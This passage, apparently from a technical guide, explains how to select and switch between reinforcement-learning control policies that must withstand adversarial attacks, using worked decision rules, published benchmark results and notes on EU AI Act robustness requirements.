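7. Test the chosen policy in its full system, with the real sensors, filters and fallback controller.

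The floor on clean return should depend on what the job requires, such as the slowest delivery round a warehouse can accept, rather than on the best candidate's score. A floor just below the best clean return would eliminate most robust policies before they were tested under attack.

Step 4 takes the most compute. Andam and colleagues report 1,382 CPU-hours for their full set of attacks. At that rate, testing five seeds of each of four candidates, or 20 policies, would take 27,640 CPU-hours, which is 18 days on a 64-core machine. To save time, they chose policies by clean return, ran 40 Robust Sarsa attackers against those, and ran the full set only on the policies that held up. Based on their average compute time, 40 such attackers take about 16 CPU-hours. Screening all 20 policies this way and fully testing the best five would take less than five days on the same machine.

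A quick screen is enough to reject a policy but not to approve it. Ranking policies by clean return is a riskier first step than requiring a minimum clean return, because ranking favours policies that do well only when no one attacks them.

### Why the choice is between policies

The attacker will face only the deployed policy, so if tests can distinguish good policies from bad ones, a good policy is the better choice even when it comes from a mediocre algorithm.

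When there isn't enough computing time to train a policy with every algorithm, evidence about algorithms still helps with choosing a shortlist. If an attacker might tamper with the motors, Ayabe and colleagues' results are a reason to include PPO. Evidence from single policies, such as Mohan and colleagues', can support a shortlist but little more. Behzadan and Hsu's ranking on the cart also appears to be based on one policy per algorithm.

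The algorithm also matters if the policy will need regular retraining, because each retraining produces a new policy. If four in five training runs pass the tests, two runs give a 96% chance of at least one usable policy. If only one in five passes, it takes 14 runs to reach the same chance. Someone who retrains every month may prefer an algorithm with consistent results to one that occasionally produces an outstanding policy.

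### Three policies and three decision rules

Suppose three candidate policies remain after the attacks. A policy's attacked return is its lowest return under any of the attacks. Its returns with and without an attack both include penalties for falls and other damage. Its regret is how far its return falls below the best candidate's under the same conditions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 5,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 |
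| Attacked return | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Share of return kept | 20% | 67% | 95% |
| Expected return, 10% chance of attack | 4,600 | 4,350 | 1,990 |
| Expected return, 50% chance of attack | 3,000 | 3,750 | 1,950 |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Largest regret | 2,000 | 500 | 3,000 |

B has a higher return than C both with and without an attacker, so C is the wrong choice however often attacks occur, even though it keeps the largest share of its return under attack.

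**Expected return** weights the two returns by the chance p that an attacker interferes in a given episode. A and B tie when

5,000 − 4,000p = 4,500 − 1,500p,

which gives p = 0.2. Below 20%, A is better, and above 20%, B is. Few people could estimate p precisely, but this rule only requires them to judge which side of 20% it is on.

The chance of attack may depend on which policy is deployed, because a fragile policy is a more attractive target. If attackers would interfere in 15% of episodes with A but only 5% with B, A's expected return is 4,400 and B's is 4,425. B is then slightly better, even though both chances are below 20%.

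**Worst case** compares only the attacked returns, so it selects B. This makes sense if attacks are almost certain or if one bad episode would be intolerable. Otherwise it can sacrifice a lot of ordinary return for a tiny gain under attack. For example, it would rank a policy that earns 3,001 in all conditions above B, even though that policy earns 1,499 points less than B in every ordinary episode and only 1 point more under attack.

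**Minimax regret** picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. B earns 500 less than A without an attacker, but A earns 2,000 less than B under attack, so B wins. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the chance of attack. Its weakness is that adding a policy can change which of the existing policies wins, even if the new one isn't chosen. If we add a policy D that earns 7,500 without an attacker and nothing under attack, the largest regret becomes 2,500 for A and 3,000 for both B and D, so A wins, although neither A nor B has changed. Anyone who uses minimax regret should therefore settle the list of candidates first.

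The same steps work on the HalfCheetah results of Andam and colleagues. Only three of the eight policies in their study of constrained training are not dominated: RaC-Radial, RaC-Mono and RaC-SA. RADIAL is dominated even though it kept the largest share of its return. RaC-Radial has the highest expected return if the chance of attack is below 38%, RaC-Mono if it is between 38% and 73%, and RaC-SA if it is above 73%.

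### When the attacked return is uncertain

A stronger attack on B could lower its attacked return and change the choice. If a is A's attacked return and b is B's, the two policies tie at

p = 500/(500 + b − a).

The table keeps A's attacked return at 1,000.

| B's attacked return | B is better if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 50% |
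| 1,000 | never |

Someone who expects attacks in 10% of episodes should choose A in every row, so further testing of B would be wasted. If they expect attacks in 25% of episodes, the choice changes when B's return under attack falls below 2,500, so it is worth testing B with more attacks.

Only the difference between a and b matters here. If a stronger attack would take another 500 points from each policy, they would still tie at 20%. The choice goes wrong when the attack is closer to its full strength on one policy than on the other.

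Running more episodes doesn't solve this problem. With 1,000 episodes and a standard deviation of 1,333, the standard error of a mean is only about 42 points. But in the tests by Andam and colleagues, changing the attack from Robust Sarsa to PA-AD lowered RaC-Mono's return on Walker2d by 1,064 points, from 2,667 to 1,603.

Uncertainty in the measured returns can also be a reason to reconsider a discarded policy. If B's attacked return is really 1,500, B no longer dominates C, and C has the best worst case of the three. A policy like C is therefore worth keeping until the gap in attacked return is clearly larger than the likely error. Even if B's attacked return is 1,500, C has a higher expected return than B only when the chance of attack is above 86%.

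### Keeping several policies

Instead of choosing between A and B, an operator could keep both and use whichever suits the conditions. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, developed a method called PROTECTED that does this for observation attacks. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who compared five algorithms.) The program works as follows:

1. Give every policy the same weight.
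2. At the start of an episode, draw one policy at random according to the weights.
3. Run it for the whole episode and record its return.
4. Divide that return by the probability of drawing the policy, and add the result to the policy's running total.
5. Make the weights proportional to e^(η × total), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and return to step 2.

The division in step 4 compensates for some policies running less often than others. Suppose an attacker can tell which policy is running and holds A to 1,000 and B to 3,000. If 5,000 counts as 1 and η = 0.1, drawing B first raises its weight from 50% to 53%, while drawing A first raises A's weight to only 51%. Over many episodes, the weights therefore move towards B.

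They move back slowly when the attacks stop. B leads A by 0.4 per episode under attack, but A leads B by only 0.1 per episode when there is no attack, so it takes about 400 clean episodes to undo the effect of 100 attacked ones.

PROTECTED limits regret over many episodes, which here means the return lost compared with always using the best single policy in the set. With K policies, T episodes and H steps that each pay between 0 and 1, the average loss per episode is at most

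2H√(K ln K/T).

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20% of the largest possible return, and reducing it to 1% takes about 320,000 episodes. The method did better in practice, finding the best policy within 800 episodes. But 800 of Hopper's eight-second episodes still take almost two hours, and a robot that breaks when it falls can't learn this way.

**Choosing which policies to keep.** PROTECTED trains the set one policy at a time. Each new policy trains alongside an attacker that looks for the conditions where the new policy most outperforms the best existing one. Training stops when that lead becomes small. Some tasks need at least 2^H policies to come close to the best possible return, but on four simulated robots, three or fewer were enough to beat earlier methods.

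Liu, Deng and colleagues also use a broader definition of dominance, in which a random mixture of policies can dominate another policy. Suppose policy E earns 4,590 without an attacker and 2,590 under attack. Neither A nor B dominates E, but using A in 20% of episodes and B in the rest averages 4,600 and 2,600, which is better than E for anyone who can switch between policies. Someone who must deploy a single policy might still choose E, because its largest regret is 410, compared with 500 for B.

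The table compares a set of five policies with WocaR, the strongest fixed policy in most of the tests. Arrows point from the clean return to the lowest return under four kinds of attack.

| Robot | WocaR | Five policies with switching |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 → 2,390 | 3,652 → 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 → 2,722 | 6,319 → 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 → 4,269 | 7,095 → 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 → 3,164 | 5,769 → 4,312 |

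The gains under attack are large on Walker2d and Ant but small on the other two robots. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes, but the search for the best policy can take far more, so the table probably leaves out the return lost during the search. Training took about twice as long as for the earlier methods. Newer robust training may also reduce the need to switch between policies. On HalfCheetah, the single RaC-SA policy from 2026 kept a return of 4,802 against thousands of attackers under the same attack budget.

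**An attacker who knows the rule.** If the attacker can't tell which policy is running, one attack has to work against the whole set. Liu, Deng and colleagues express this attacker's aim as

min over ν of max over ω of E[J(π, ν)], with π drawn from ω,

where ν is the attack, J is the return and ω is the set of weights. The attacker expects the program to find the best policy against any fixed attack, so it looks for the attack that leaves even that policy with a low return. For A and B, the options might look like this:

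| Attack | A's return | B's return | Return once the weights have settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at A | 1,000 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Aimed at B | 4,600 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Aimed at both | 2,500 | 3,300 | 3,300 |

The informed attacker would target both policies, and switching between them would still earn 300 points more than B's worst case. If the attacker can recognize the active policy, perhaps from the robot's gait, that advantage disappears and the long-run return falls to B's worst case of 3,000.

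A predictable rule for switching policies is easier to exploit than random draws because an attacker can time attacks more easily. Suppose the system runs A until a bad episode, then runs B for ten episodes and returns to A. An attacker who can interfere in only one episode in eleven waits for A each time, and the system averages 4,182 per episode. With the same number of attacks, it would average 4,364 if it always used B and 4,636 if it always used A.

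The switching rule also needs a measure of return that the attacker can't falsify. A simulator provides the true reward, but a real robot may calculate its reward from the sensors under attack.

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) applied switching to simulated drones that have to avoid moving obstacles. They trained several DDPG policies against action attacks of different strengths and added an ordinary policy. They chose between these policies using discounted Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each policy from its record and picks the policy with the highest draw. The method gives old results less weight, so the system can respond faster when an attack starts or stops. For example, if each new result multiplies the weight of earlier ones by 0.9, a result from 20 uses ago keeps 12% of its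 original weight.

The drones flew shorter paths and avoided conflicts more often than drones with a fixed robust policy, under both PGD and spoofing attacks. The feedback is based on how far an attack shifts the estimated values of actions, so the system may be able to react before a crash. But those estimates depend on the observations, and an attacker who knows the switching rule might find false readings that cause harm without shifting the estimates much. PGD and spoofing don't require knowledge of the rule, so good results against them don't show that the system would withstand such an attacker.

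### How the choice goes wrong

**Tuning on the test attack.** If the same attack guides the tuning and provides the final score, the winner may be robust only to that attack. On HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues measured returns of 4,681 for RaC-Radial and 4,670 for RaC-Mono under Robust Sarsa. RaC-Radial also had the higher clean return, so someone who used only Robust Sarsa would have discarded RaC-Mono as worse on both measures. Under SA-RL, however, RaC-Radial's return was 3,728 and RaC-Mono's was 4,698. Reserving one kind of attack for the final test guards against this mistake, but if the team changes the policies because of a poor result, the next final test needs a new attack.

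Deploying the best policy from 20 training runs is sensible, but luck inflates its score. If all 20 policies have a true attacked return of 3,000 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 200, the highest measured return will be about 3,370 on average. Retesting every finalist with new episodes and newly trained attackers gives fairer scores for the decision rule.

Deploying a retrained policy without retesting it is risky because its new parameters may bring new weaknesses, even if the algorithm, settings and clean return are the same. If each training run has a one-in-five chance of producing a fragile policy, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five untested updates is fragile. Changing the stored means and variances used to rescale the sensor readings can also change the policy's behaviour, even if its parameters stay the same.

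Attackers trained against the previous policy can speed up the retest of a new one. Behzadan and Hsu note in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* that an attacker trained against one policy can be used to test others. If an old attacker defeats the new policy, the team can reject that policy without further testing. If none does, the team still needs to train new attackers against it, because the old ones learned the weaknesses of a different policy. Keeping the previous policy and the runner-up available gives the operator a fallback if the update fails.

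### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Some deployments must also meet legal requirements. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, with measures against attacks such as adversarial examples and data poisoning (European Commission, *Article 15*). The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions. After a postponement that took effect in July 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Annex III includes AI used in critical infrastructure,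 according to the National Law Review, and Annex I covers systems such as AI built into medical devices or machinery.
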